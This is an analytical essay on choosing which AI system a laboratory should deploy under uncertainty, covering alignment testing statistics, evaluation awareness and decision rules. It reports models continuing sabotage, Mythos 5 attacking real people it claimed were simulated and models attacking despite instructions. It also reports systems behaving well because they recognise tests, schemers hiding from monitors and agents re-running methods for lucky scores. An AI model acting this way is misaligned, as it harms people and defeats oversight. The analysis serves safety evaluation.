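No way of dividing the runs helps much when candidates are nearly equal, since halving the gap between two candidates quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. In another set of tests, AISI measured how often several Claude models, also from Anthropic, would actively continue an attempt at sabotage. The rate was 7 percent for Mythos Preview, 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 percent for Opus 4.6. To distinguish 3 percent from 4 percent, with a gap of twice its standard error, a tester would need about 2,700 runs of each model. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, but its true rate may not be zero. Even after 300 clean runs, a true rate of up to about 1 percent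 would still be plausible.

Sequential halving selects for the highest average score, which may be the wrong criterion for a system that has to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4 percent, with an average of 85.8.

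A gap of about two points on the usual measure grew to about 12 on the stricter consistency score, so a laboratory choosing among these five would learn more from the stricter score. The absolute scores are less informative, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of a panel of models had already got wrong.

Extra test runs also measure only the system the laboratory tested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models to write insecure computer code and checked whether they became misaligned on unrelated topics. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of training. Two models became misaligned both times and three only once. A laboratory that tests a model from one training run and deploys a model from another has therefore not tested the model it deploys,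 even if both runs used the same recipe. In the worst-affected model, the misalignment appeared after step 8 of about 40, so even a later stage of the same run may need a new test.

### What a pass means

Suppose a developer's training methods produce an aligned system 10 percent of the time. The developer has a test that 90 percent of aligned systems pass and 90 percent of misaligned systems fail. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. So a system that passes has only a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

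The same calculation is shorter in odds:

**odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned system passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one does)**

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

The result holds only for a *held-out test*, which the developer uses to judge finished systems and never to train them. Training changes a system in small steps towards a better score. If a slight adjustment would let a misaligned system pass the test without changing its aims, training is likely to make that adjustment. Every system might then pass, and the chance that a passing system is aligned would still be 10 percent.

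The developer can keep the test informative by discarding each system that fails and training a new one by a different method. This still selects for passing, but from systems that nobody trained to pass, so the 50 percent figure still holds. However, because only 18 percent of systems pass, the developer has to train an average of between five and six for each pass, and few deadlines would allow that with the largest systems.

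In the running example, this difference can decide the choice between B and C. If C passes a held-out test that is 90 percent accurate, confidence in C rises from 0.60 to 0.93 and its value from 57 to 88. If the laboratory trained C to pass that test, confidence may stay at 0.60, which leaves B ahead by a point. Averaged over passes and failures, the held-out test raises the expected outcome from 58 to 72.3. A perfect test would raise it to 76.7.

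Suppose the developer whose systems are aligned 10 percent of the time adds a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If a system passes both, the odds that it is aligned rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the same misaligned systems pass both tests, the second pass adds no evidence. Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. If half of the misaligned systems that pass the first test also pass the second, the probability that a system is aligned after two passes is about 64 percent.

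Independent tests are therefore more useful than repeated ones, but they are hard to find. Two tests with different questions may share a weakness if both rely on the system's own explanation of its behavior, or if the same AI model grades both.

Using a model from another company as the grader may not help much either. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published psychology experiments, compares AI models' judgements with people's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments. This is only indirect evidence, because predicting human judgements is a different task from detecting misalignment.

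The 50 percent figure also assumes that each new training method has an independent 10 percent chance of working. Critics of the held-out approach object that methods from the same research community, applied to similar systems, probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is easy and every method works, and a 90 percent chance that none does.

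If the first system passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50 percent. But if the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the probability is 10 percent. If the first two fail and the third passes, the probability is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps training new systems until one passes will eventually get a pass even in the hopeless case, so anyone judging the result needs to know how many earlier systems failed.

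The starting odds also limit how useful a weak test can be. If 1 percent of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Held-out tests are most useful when some methods work, others don't, and the tests can distinguish them reasonably well.

**When to train on the signal.** Training on a good measure of alignment might help produce an aligned system, and a developer who holds the measure out gives up that benefit. Suppose that training against the 90 percent test makes it useless as a test but raises the share of aligned systems from 10 to 60 percent. The developer is then better off training on it, because 60 percent is higher than the 50 percent from holding it out, and only one training run is needed. If training raises the share only to 40 percent, holding the test out is better,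 provided the developer can do the extra runs.

Training against a monitor that catches scheming is riskier. Suppose a recipe has a 40 percent chance of producing an aligned system, a 50 percent chance of producing a schemer that the monitor can catch, and a 10 percent chance of producing one that it cannot. If training only removes the detectable schemers, without favouring aligned systems over hidden schemers, the result is 80 percent aligned and 20 percent hidden. This doubles both the chance of an aligned system and the chance of a schemer that nobody would notice. A laboratory that would have responded to a detected schemer by using an older system is now in more danger. To keep hidden schemers at 10 percent, the training would have to produce nine aligned systems for each hidden schemer, instead of the original four.

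How well such training carries over to new situations can partly be tested. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and tried to raise a small model's score on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and nobody told them that there was also a held-out benchmark.

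For all ten faults, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. This supports training on several varied signals and reserving others for testing. The evidence is weaker for the most capable systems, because the models in the main experiments had only 2 to 7 billion parameters and were probably much less able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

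### Why the top scorer is overrated

The highest score among several candidates usually overstates that candidate's quality, even if every test is fair. Each score reflects both quality and luck, and the candidate that comes first has usually had good luck. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006.

How much the top score overstates a system's true quality depends on how much the candidates differ in true quality, how noisy the tests are, and how many candidates there are. Suppose true quality averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and test noise also has a standard deviation of 10. With three candidates, the top score averages 82, but the top scorer's true quality averages only 76. A laboratory that picks the top scorer would therefore overrate it by an average of 6 points, or 0.6 standard deviations. With 150 candidates,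 it would overrate it by about 19 points, or 1.9 standard deviations.

The usual correction is to pull each score back towards the average, a step called shrinkage:

**corrected score = average + [true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)] × (score − average)**

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so with both standard deviations at 10, the fraction is 100 ÷ 200, or one half. The laboratory should therefore halve each candidate's distance from the average. With an average of 70, a score of 82 becomes 76.

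If all the tests are equally noisy, shrinkage does not change the ranking, but it can change whether the winner appears good enough. A laboratory that requires a quality of 80 to release a system might approve one that scored 82, even though the best estimate of its quality is 76.

Correcting for noise can change the ranking if the laboratory has tested some candidates more than others. Suppose the average score is 70, B scores 80 in long tests with a noise of 5 points, and C scores 86 in a short test with a noise of 20. After correction, B keeps four fifths of its distance from the average and falls to 78, while C keeps one fifth and falls to about 73. The newest candidate has often been tested least, so uncorrected scores will tend to overstate its ability.

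Shrinkage pulls a score towards an average, and which average to use is debatable. If C comes from a new kind of training, the scores of older systems may be a poor guide to its quality. The formula also assumes that both quality and noise follow a bell curve. A system that has learned to exploit the test can score well without being good, and halving its distance from the average then leaves the estimate too high.

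A fresh test of the winner doesn't depend on these assumptions, as long as nobody uses the new result to choose again. Chen and colleagues note that their best method was the best of roughly 150, so its score was "biased upwards". In two later checks, they used the held-out benchmark to pick among the leading methods, so they treated it as part of the selection and relied on Petri for an independent result. In Petri, an AI auditor invents scenarios meant to draw out bad behaviour. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri comparisons.

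Some agents in the study exploited the curse. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a luckier score. These re-runs were the only form of cheating that succeeded, and one of them reached the top three for its fault. A hurried human team could do the same without meaning to cheat, by repeating a disappointing test and keeping the better result. The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

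Choosing the questions after seeing the answers produces a similar error. Schreiber and Goldstein examined an effect first studied by Betley and colleagues, and they point out that the original study featured eight questions chosen for their interesting results. The models gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of these, but to only 6 percent of 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed beforehand. The selection made the models look worse than they were, but a developer picking examples for a launch could make them look better in the same way.

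### Systems that recognise tests

More runs and fresh questions don't help if a system behaves well because it recognises a test. After the July incident, AISI's report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The report recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders instead and, when it held back, how it explained this in its written reasoning.

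| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
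| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 tie for first place, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. It might attack more often if attacking were easier, and more skilled successors might too. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5.5's zero is uncertain for a different reason. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 percent of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, but identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models were much more aware of being in such a test. So the fall from 60 percent to almost zero may reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently tell which.

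Suspicion can also make a system look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed that nobody real was involved, in which case its 32 percent attack rate overstates what it would do in a real exercise. The attacks still broke its instructions, and such a belief can be wrong. Mythos 5 stated that the real people it attacked in July were simulated.

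Asking a candidate what it would do can't replace watching it do the task. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces included, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the research frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm.

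Developers can check a model's internal workings, as well as its written reasoning, for signs that it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Someone comparing these models would need that estimate to know how far to mark down each one's results.

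A candidate's ability to recognise a test can change which candidate the laboratory should test. Suppose that C, if misaligned, would recognise the laboratory's test half the time and behave perfectly whenever it did. The test would catch it 45 percent of the time instead of 90. Testing C would raise the expected outcome from 58 to 63.8, less than half the gain from a test that C never recognised. If B is an older system that doesn't recognise the test, testing B would raise it to 68.4. The laboratory should then use its one test on B, even though it knows least about C.

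## Choosing when the probabilities are in dispute

People at a laboratory can run every test they have time for and still disagree about how far to trust the candidate systems. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes one cause, which econometricians call an *identification problem*. This is a gap in knowledge that collecting more data of the same kind cannot close. A million more runs of AISI's simulated exercises, for example, would not show whether newer Claude models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test.

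In the running example, "alignment is easy" has so far had a probability of one half. Suppose the laboratory's committee now abandons that figure. One member puts the probability at 15 percent, another at 70 percent, and a third refuses to name a number.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can express as numerical probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The committee faces uncertainty, because nobody has a record of how often alignment turns out to be easy in similar cases. The term *deep uncertainty* also covers disputes in which each party has a probability but they cannot agree on one.

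Many theorists doubted that the distinction made any difference to behaviour, since anyone who places a bet seems to be relying on some odds. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that some reasonable choices fit no odds. The best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather win $100 for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences.

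Ellsberg observed that people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call this dislike of unknown odds ubiquitous in the real world.

Preferring known odds may still be a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage held that people comparing two bets should ignore any outcome in which both pay the same. Yellow pays nothing in both of the first two bets and $100 in both of the others, so on Savage's view it should not reverse anyone's preference. People who keep their original answers reply that "black or yellow" has a known chance of two in three, and that they value knowing the odds.

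### Where the best choice changes

The committee can rule out some options without using probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard any option that is *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The fallback, letting the rival go ahead, is worth 30 in both states, and A is worth at least 48, so the committee can discard the fallback, but none of the candidates is dominated. Dominitz and Manski add that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways.

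The committee can still work out which candidate has the highest expected value at each probability. If *p* is the probability that alignment is easy, the expected values are 48 + 9*p* for A, 44 + 28*p* for B, and 28.5 + 57*p* for C.

| Probability that alignment is easy | A | B | C | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 48.9 | 46.8 | 34.2 | A |
| 30% | 50.7 | 52.4 | 45.6 | B |
| 50% | 52.5 | 58 | 57 | B |
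| 70% | 54.3 | 63.6 | 68.4 | C |
| 90% | 56.1 | 69.2 | 79.8 | C |

A is best below 21 percent, B from 21 to 53 percent, and C above that.

These switching points are often more useful than a single answer because they show which disagreements affect the choice. Two people who estimate 25 and 50 percent should both choose B, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement, while two people who estimate 50 and 60 percent should choose differently even though their estimates are closer. The committee only has to agree on whether the probability is below 21 percent, above 53 percent, or in between, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

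The map also shows how much the committee would lose by choosing wrongly. Picking B when the right figure is 60 percent loses about 2 points compared with C, while picking C when the right figure is 15 percent loses about 12 points compared with A. So a committee that is unsure which side of 53 percent it is on would lose little either way, as long as it is confident that the probability isn't very low.

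The switching points depend on all the other figures in the example. Raising C's fidelity from 95 to 97 lowers the upper point from 53 to 49 percent, and valuing a catastrophe at −50 instead of 0 raises the two points to about 57 and 67 percent. If several of these figures are in dispute, the map needs more dimensions and becomes hard to read.

### Rules that use no probabilities

The third member of the committee, who won't give a probability, can't use the map to pick a candidate. Decision theorists have proposed several conflicting rules for this situation.

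| What the rule compares | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst result (maximin) | 48 | 44 | 28.5 | A |
| Best result (maximax) | 57 | 72 | 85.5 | C |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 28.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | B |
| Average with equal weights (Laplace) | 52.5 | 58 | 57 | B |

**Maximin** selects the option whose worst possible result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald took the idea from game theory. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a cautious decision maker treats nature as an opponent who will see the choice and respond with the most damaging state. That makes sense when there is a real opponent, such as a hacker looking for a system's weakest point. But nature isn't trying to do damage, and whether alignment is hard doesn't depend on which candidate the laboratory picks.

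A weakness of maximin is that a very unlikely state can determine the choice. Suppose a committee member describes a third state, with a probability of one in a million, in which alignment is almost impossible. In that state A is worth 29, B is worth 10 and C is worth 0, while the rival's system is still worth 30 because it is too weak to do much harm. Maximin now selects the fallback. The laboratory would give up 18 points if alignment is hard and 27 if it is easy, to gain one point in a state that almost certainly won't occur. To use the rule sensibly, the committee has to decide which states are too improbable to list, and that is a judgement about probability.

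**Maximax**, the most optimistic rule, compares only the options' best results and selects C for its 85.5 points. Hardly anyone would recommend it for an irreversible decision. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that gives some weight to each option's best result and the remaining weight to its worst. In the running example, all three candidates do best if alignment is easy, so the weight on the best result has the same effect as a probability that alignment is easy. A weight of 40 percent selects B, and a weight of 60 percent selects C.

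With more than two states, Hurwicz's rule ignores every result between the best and the worst. Two systems might each be worth 28.5 at worst and 85.5 at best, while in a state of moderate difficulty one is worth 80 and the other 30. The rule rates them equally, although the first is never worse and sometimes much better. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) discusses this conflict with dominance and suggests resolving it by taking the middle results into account.

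**Equal weights**, a rule named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every state as equally likely. It selects B here, but the choice can change without any new evidence about AI, because it depends on how the committee divides up the states. If the committee lists two ways for alignment to be easy and one way for it to be hard, "easy" gets a weight of two thirds and C comes first. If it lists one way for alignment to be easy and four for it to be hard, "easy" gets one fifth and A wins by 0.2 points.

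**Minimax regret**, proposed by Savage, measures how far each result falls short of the best the laboratory could have achieved in the same state, and favors the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If alignment is easy, C is best at 85.5 and B is worth 72, so B's regret is 13.5. If alignment is hard, A is best at 48 and B is worth 44, so B's regret is 4. B's largest regret is therefore 13.5, which is lower than the largest regret for A or C.

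This rule is attractive because it counts missed benefits as well as harm. Manski contrasts it with the usual way of testing a new medical treatment against an old one. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, regardless of how much patients would lose from each mistake. A laboratory that kept A unless C was "significantly" better would be following the same convention. But wrongly keeping A loses 28.5 points and wrongly moving to C loses 19.5, so the laboratory would be guarding more strictly against the smaller loss.

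### How a system nobody uses can change the choice

The drawback of minimax regret appears when the list of options changes. Suppose an engineer proposes D, a reckless system worth 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard.

| | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret | Largest regret without D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 43 | 0 | 43 | 28.5 |
| B | 28 | 4 | 28 | 13.5 |
| C | 14.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
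| D | 0 | 48 | 48 | – |

D has the largest regret of the four, so it is not chosen under the rule. Yet adding D changes the choice from B to C, even though B and C themselves have not changed. D does better in the easy state than the other three, which increases B's regret there.

This makes the rule easy to manipulate. A committee member who wants C only has to propose another system that would be worth more than 91.5 if alignment is easy and very little if it is hard. Defenders can reply that if D is available, passing it up is a loss in the easy state and belongs in the calculation, but this doesn't help much when the committee would never use D. The committee could exclude such systems from the start, but because D is not dominated, the committee would need another reason to exclude it, and people who disagree about the probabilities may disagree about that too.

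Manski also considers decisions that can be divided, such as giving one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. Minimax regret then favours a mixture, which limits the damage from either kind of mistake. In the original example, without D, giving about a third of the work to C and the rest to B would lower the largest regret from 13.5 to about 9.

For AI systems, that result depends on harm being proportional to each system's share of the work. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the mixture succeeds only when both systems are aligned. If failures are independent, the chance of that in the hard state is 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5 percent. The mixture is then worth about 14 points and has a regret of 34, which is worse than using any of the three candidates alone.

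### Why no rule avoids all the faults

The mathematician John Milnor made an early attempt to compare such rules by the conditions they satisfy (Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*). Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet all of the following:

- Adding an option doesn't change how two others compare.
- If neither of two states is more probable than the other, swapping an option's results between them makes it neither better nor worse.
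- Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state, is the better option.
- If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

The proof needs only three options, and nobody can say which state is more probable.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
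| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without Z, and with 2a and 2b treated as a single state, X pays 2 in state 1 and 1 in the combined state, while Y pays 1 and 2. X and Y are therefore equally good, and neither splitting the combined state nor adding Z can change that. Z is Y with the payoffs in states 1 and 2b swapped, so Y and Z are equally good too, and so are X and Z. But Z pays as much as X in states 1 and 2b and more in state 2a, so it should be better.

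Every rule therefore violates at least one of the conditions. Minimax regret breaks the one about added options, equal weights breaks the one about splitting states, and maximin can rate two options equally when one dominates the other. Gustafsson uses the result to defend equal weights, arguing that if every plausible rule is sensitive to how people divide up the states, that sensitivity is no special objection to equal weights. But the committee still needs a reason to list two states rather than five.

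### Rules that use a range of probabilities

Committee members who cannot agree on one probability may still agree that it lies between 30 and 60 percent. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), analyse a rule for this situation. The decision maker calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

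All three candidates do worst when alignment is most likely to be hard, so the committee needs to compare them only at the 30 percent end of the range. There A is worth 50.7, B 52.4 and C 45.6, so the committee should pick B. If the range runs from 10 to 60 percent, the lowest values are 48.9 for A, 46.8 for B and 34.2 for C, so the committee should pick A. A range of 0 to 100 percent gives the same answer as maximin, and a range containing a single figure gives the same answer as ordinary expected value.

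The rule also explains the choices about the urn. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. A bet on black may have no chance of winning, while a bet on red has a chance of one third. A bet on "black or yellow" has a chance of two thirds, while a bet on "red or yellow" may have a chance of only one third. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest chance will prefer red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second.

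Its weakness is that the most pessimistic person can decide the choice. A single member who says 10 percent moves the choice from B to A, however many others say 50. A milder version, close to what Ellsberg observed, averages the worst figure with a best estimate. If a committee's best estimate is 50 percent, its worst case is 10 percent, and it weights the two equally, it acts as if the probability were 30 percent and picks B.

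Another approach is to keep only the comparisons that give the same result across the whole range. B beats A at every probability between 30 and 60 percent, so the committee can rule out A. Whether B beats C depends on the true probability, so the committee has to choose between them in some other way.

**Smooth ambiguity aversion**, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, takes every opinion into account but penalises options on which the opinions diverge. Suppose the laboratory equally trusts two advisers, who put the probability that alignment is easy at 90 and 10 percent. It first calculates each candidate's expected value according to each adviser. It then puts those values through a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, takes the average, and converts back:

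**value = (½ × √value for the first adviser + ½ × √value for the second adviser)²**

C is worth 79.8 according to one adviser and 34.2 according to the other. The average is 57, but the formula gives 54.6. B's figures are 69.2 and 46.8, which average 58, and the formula lowers this only to 57.5. B's lead over C therefore grows from one point to almost three. A more sharply curved function would penalise disagreement more, and at the extreme only the pessimistic adviser would count and A would win.

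This rule separates how much the advisers disagree from how much the laboratory minds that disagreement. But the laboratory has to express its trust in each adviser as a probability, and someone who refused to give the first kind of probability may refuse to give this one too. It also has to choose the function. People can argue about a square root as easily as about a probability, and most will have weaker intuitions about it.

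**Info-gap theory**, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The user works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls below the minimum, then picks the option that tolerates the largest error. Suppose the best estimate of the probability is 50 percent and the committee wants an expected value of at least 50 points. A meets that minimum if the probability is above 22.2 percent, B if it is above 21.4, and C if it is above 37.7. B tolerates slightly more error than A, so the committee picks B. If the committee would accept 49 points, A tolerates an error of 39 percentage points and B tolerates 32, so it picks A.

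The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, info-gap's most persistent critic, argues that it is a form of maximin applied to the neighbourhood of the best estimate. People use the method because their estimate may be wildly wrong, but it mainly tests conditions close to that estimate. This does little harm in the running example, because only one number is in dispute and all three candidates fail as it moves in the same direction. If the committee also disputed the candidates' fidelities and the rival's strength, an option could look robust only because the estimate happened to be far from the conditions in which that option fails.

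### Whether every choice implies a probability

Bayesians, who hold that people should express their uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, object to all of these rules. They argue that the laboratory has to choose something, and that its choice implies probabilities even if it doesn't state them. Picking A is the best bet only if alignment has less than a 21 percent chance of being easy. Bayesians would ask a committee that doesn't believe this why it is picking A.

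The reply is strongest when everyone's beliefs favor the same option. Suppose the three members privately put the probability at 30, 40 and 50 percent, and adopt maximin because they can't agree on a figure. They then choose A, although all three think B is better.

Minimax regret sometimes matches a Bayesian choice. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) compares a known policy with one whose value could lie anywhere between two bounds. The minimax-regret choice is the one a Bayesian who expects the midpoint would make. Similarly, if the laboratory considers only B and C, their largest regrets are 13.5 and 15.5, so minimax regret selects B, as expected value does at a probability of one half.

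Adding system D breaks the match. Before D is added, choosing B is consistent with a probability between 21 and 53 percent. Afterwards, choosing C over both B and D requires a probability between 53 and 66 percent. A Bayesian would conclude that adding an inferior option changed the committee's beliefs about alignment.

Critics of the Bayesian view can point to the urn, where no set of probabilities fits all of people's choices taken together. They can also deny that choosing A reveals a belief, since a person may choose it out of caution. Dominitz and Manski object instead that people often have little credible basis for choosing a starting probability. They discuss surveys with missing answers, but their objection also applies to choosing an AI system. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, and a figure like "58 points" looks more scientific than the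 guess it is based on.

Both sides have a point, and a committee can use the Bayesian reply as a check without accepting the whole theory. Whatever rule it follows, it can work out which probabilities would justify its choice and see whether any of its members believes them. If none does, the committee should at least be able to explain what else justifies the choice, such as a special duty of caution.

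### Stress tests instead of a formula

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, on the grounds that their models provided insight and not predictions. RAND researchers later developed *robust decision making*, a method that uses models to find out where plans break down. It works in rounds:

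1. The parties list their goals, their options and the quantities they are unsure about, and build a model that connects them. They don't have to agree on the likely values of those quantities.
2. Analysts run the model for each option in many possible futures, each with a different combination of values.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option does well from those in which it fails.
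4. The parties compare the weaknesses, redesign the options to reduce them, and repeat the tests.

An early application of this method compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology across 1,611 possible futures, and a combination of the two proved robust. Most decision analysis first seeks agreement on the probabilities, then derives a choice from them. This method doesn't require that agreement, so parties to a dispute can support the same plan for different reasons.

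A small version for the running example could vary the chance that alignment is easy (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent) and B's chance of being aligned in the hard state (40, 55 or 70 percent, rather than the fixed 55 used so far). This gives 15 futures. Suppose an option passes if its expected value is within 10 points of the best candidate's.

| | Futures passed | Conditions in which it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
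| A | 7 of 15 | Alignment is at least 70% likely to be easy, or at least 30% likely if B is more reliable than expected |
| B | 12 of 15 | Alignment is 90% likely to be easy, unless B is more reliable than expected; or 10% likely, if B is less reliable than expected |
| C | 11 of 15 | Alignment is 10% likely to be easy, or 30% likely if B is more reliable than expected |

The right-hand column is more informative than the count because it shows that B's weak spots are at the two extremes, where the committee would do better with C or A. The committee could therefore use B, monitor it for signs of misalignment, and switch to A if they appear. If monitoring would catch half of the cases of misalignment in B early enough to prevent harm, and A's failures are independent of B's at any given level of alignment difficulty, this revised plan stays within 8 points of the best candidate in all 15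 futures.

But the monitoring figure is a guess, and a scheming system would try to hide until switching was no longer possible. So the next round should include futures in which monitoring catches nothing. In those futures the revised plan does no better than B alone, and the committee learns that its decision now depends on how good the monitoring is.

The method also has limits. Counting futures still gives them equal weight, so the committee could improve C's score by adding more futures in which alignment is probably easy. Practitioners therefore tend to use the results to show trade-offs rather than to rank the options. The tests also can't cover a future nobody thought to include. A full exercise, with many parties and a detailed simulation, may take longer than the deadline allows, though a laboratory could do one as small as this in an afternoon.

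### How far the applications to AI reach

Recent work brings these ideas into AI policy mostly as general advice. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and seeking robust solutions when the world is changing fast, but doesn't focus specifically on AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) starts from deep uncertainty about AI itself and proposes that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, that they adjust quickly as conditions change, and that their risk thresholds account for how complex systems behave. These are sensible aims for a regulator, but they don't help a laboratory choose between B and C.

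Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, comes closer by proposing to compare AI decision policies over many simulated worlds. In one example, two policies run for 20 steps. At each step, conditions have a 2 percent chance of turning bad and staying bad. An aggressive policy earns slightly more than a cautious one in good conditions but suffers a large one-off loss when conditions turn bad. Over 200,000 simulations, their average scores are almost the same (8.75 and 8.87), but the aggressive policy ends in disaster 7.8 percent of the time and the cautious one 2 percent. Duffey would first set a limit on such risks, then compare averages only among the policies that meet it.

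This would matter for candidates B and C, which also have similar averages and different chances of catastrophe. But the simulation treats the 2 percent chance per step as known, and the near-tie in averages depends on it. If the chance were 1 percent per step, the aggressive policy would lead by almost 2 points on average, and its risk of disaster would be about 4 percent, which is within some limits but not others. Duffey accepts that all the results are conditional on the simulated worlds and asks users to test how sensitive the results are.

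Other researchers build the rules into AI systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses minimax regret in training to prevent a system from learning a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that choose repeatedly between two slot machines. An unknown and possibly hostile process resets the machines' chances of paying out before every turn. The agent that plans for the worst case has lower worst-case regret than a conventional agent. The drawback is that it never learns to favour a machine that keeps paying more, though it does learn in a different set-up with random rewards.

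A laboratory that reasoned like this agent would ignore a long record of good behaviour by C. That would be right if C were behaving well only to win trust, but very wasteful otherwise.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a Bayesian approach to adjust an AI's authority as evidence about it changes. In its artificial test cases, the AI gets less authority when its behaviour deteriorates and more when its evidence becomes more reliable. The researchers knew the true conditions in those cases because they had set them, but the committee doesn't know the true conditions it faces.

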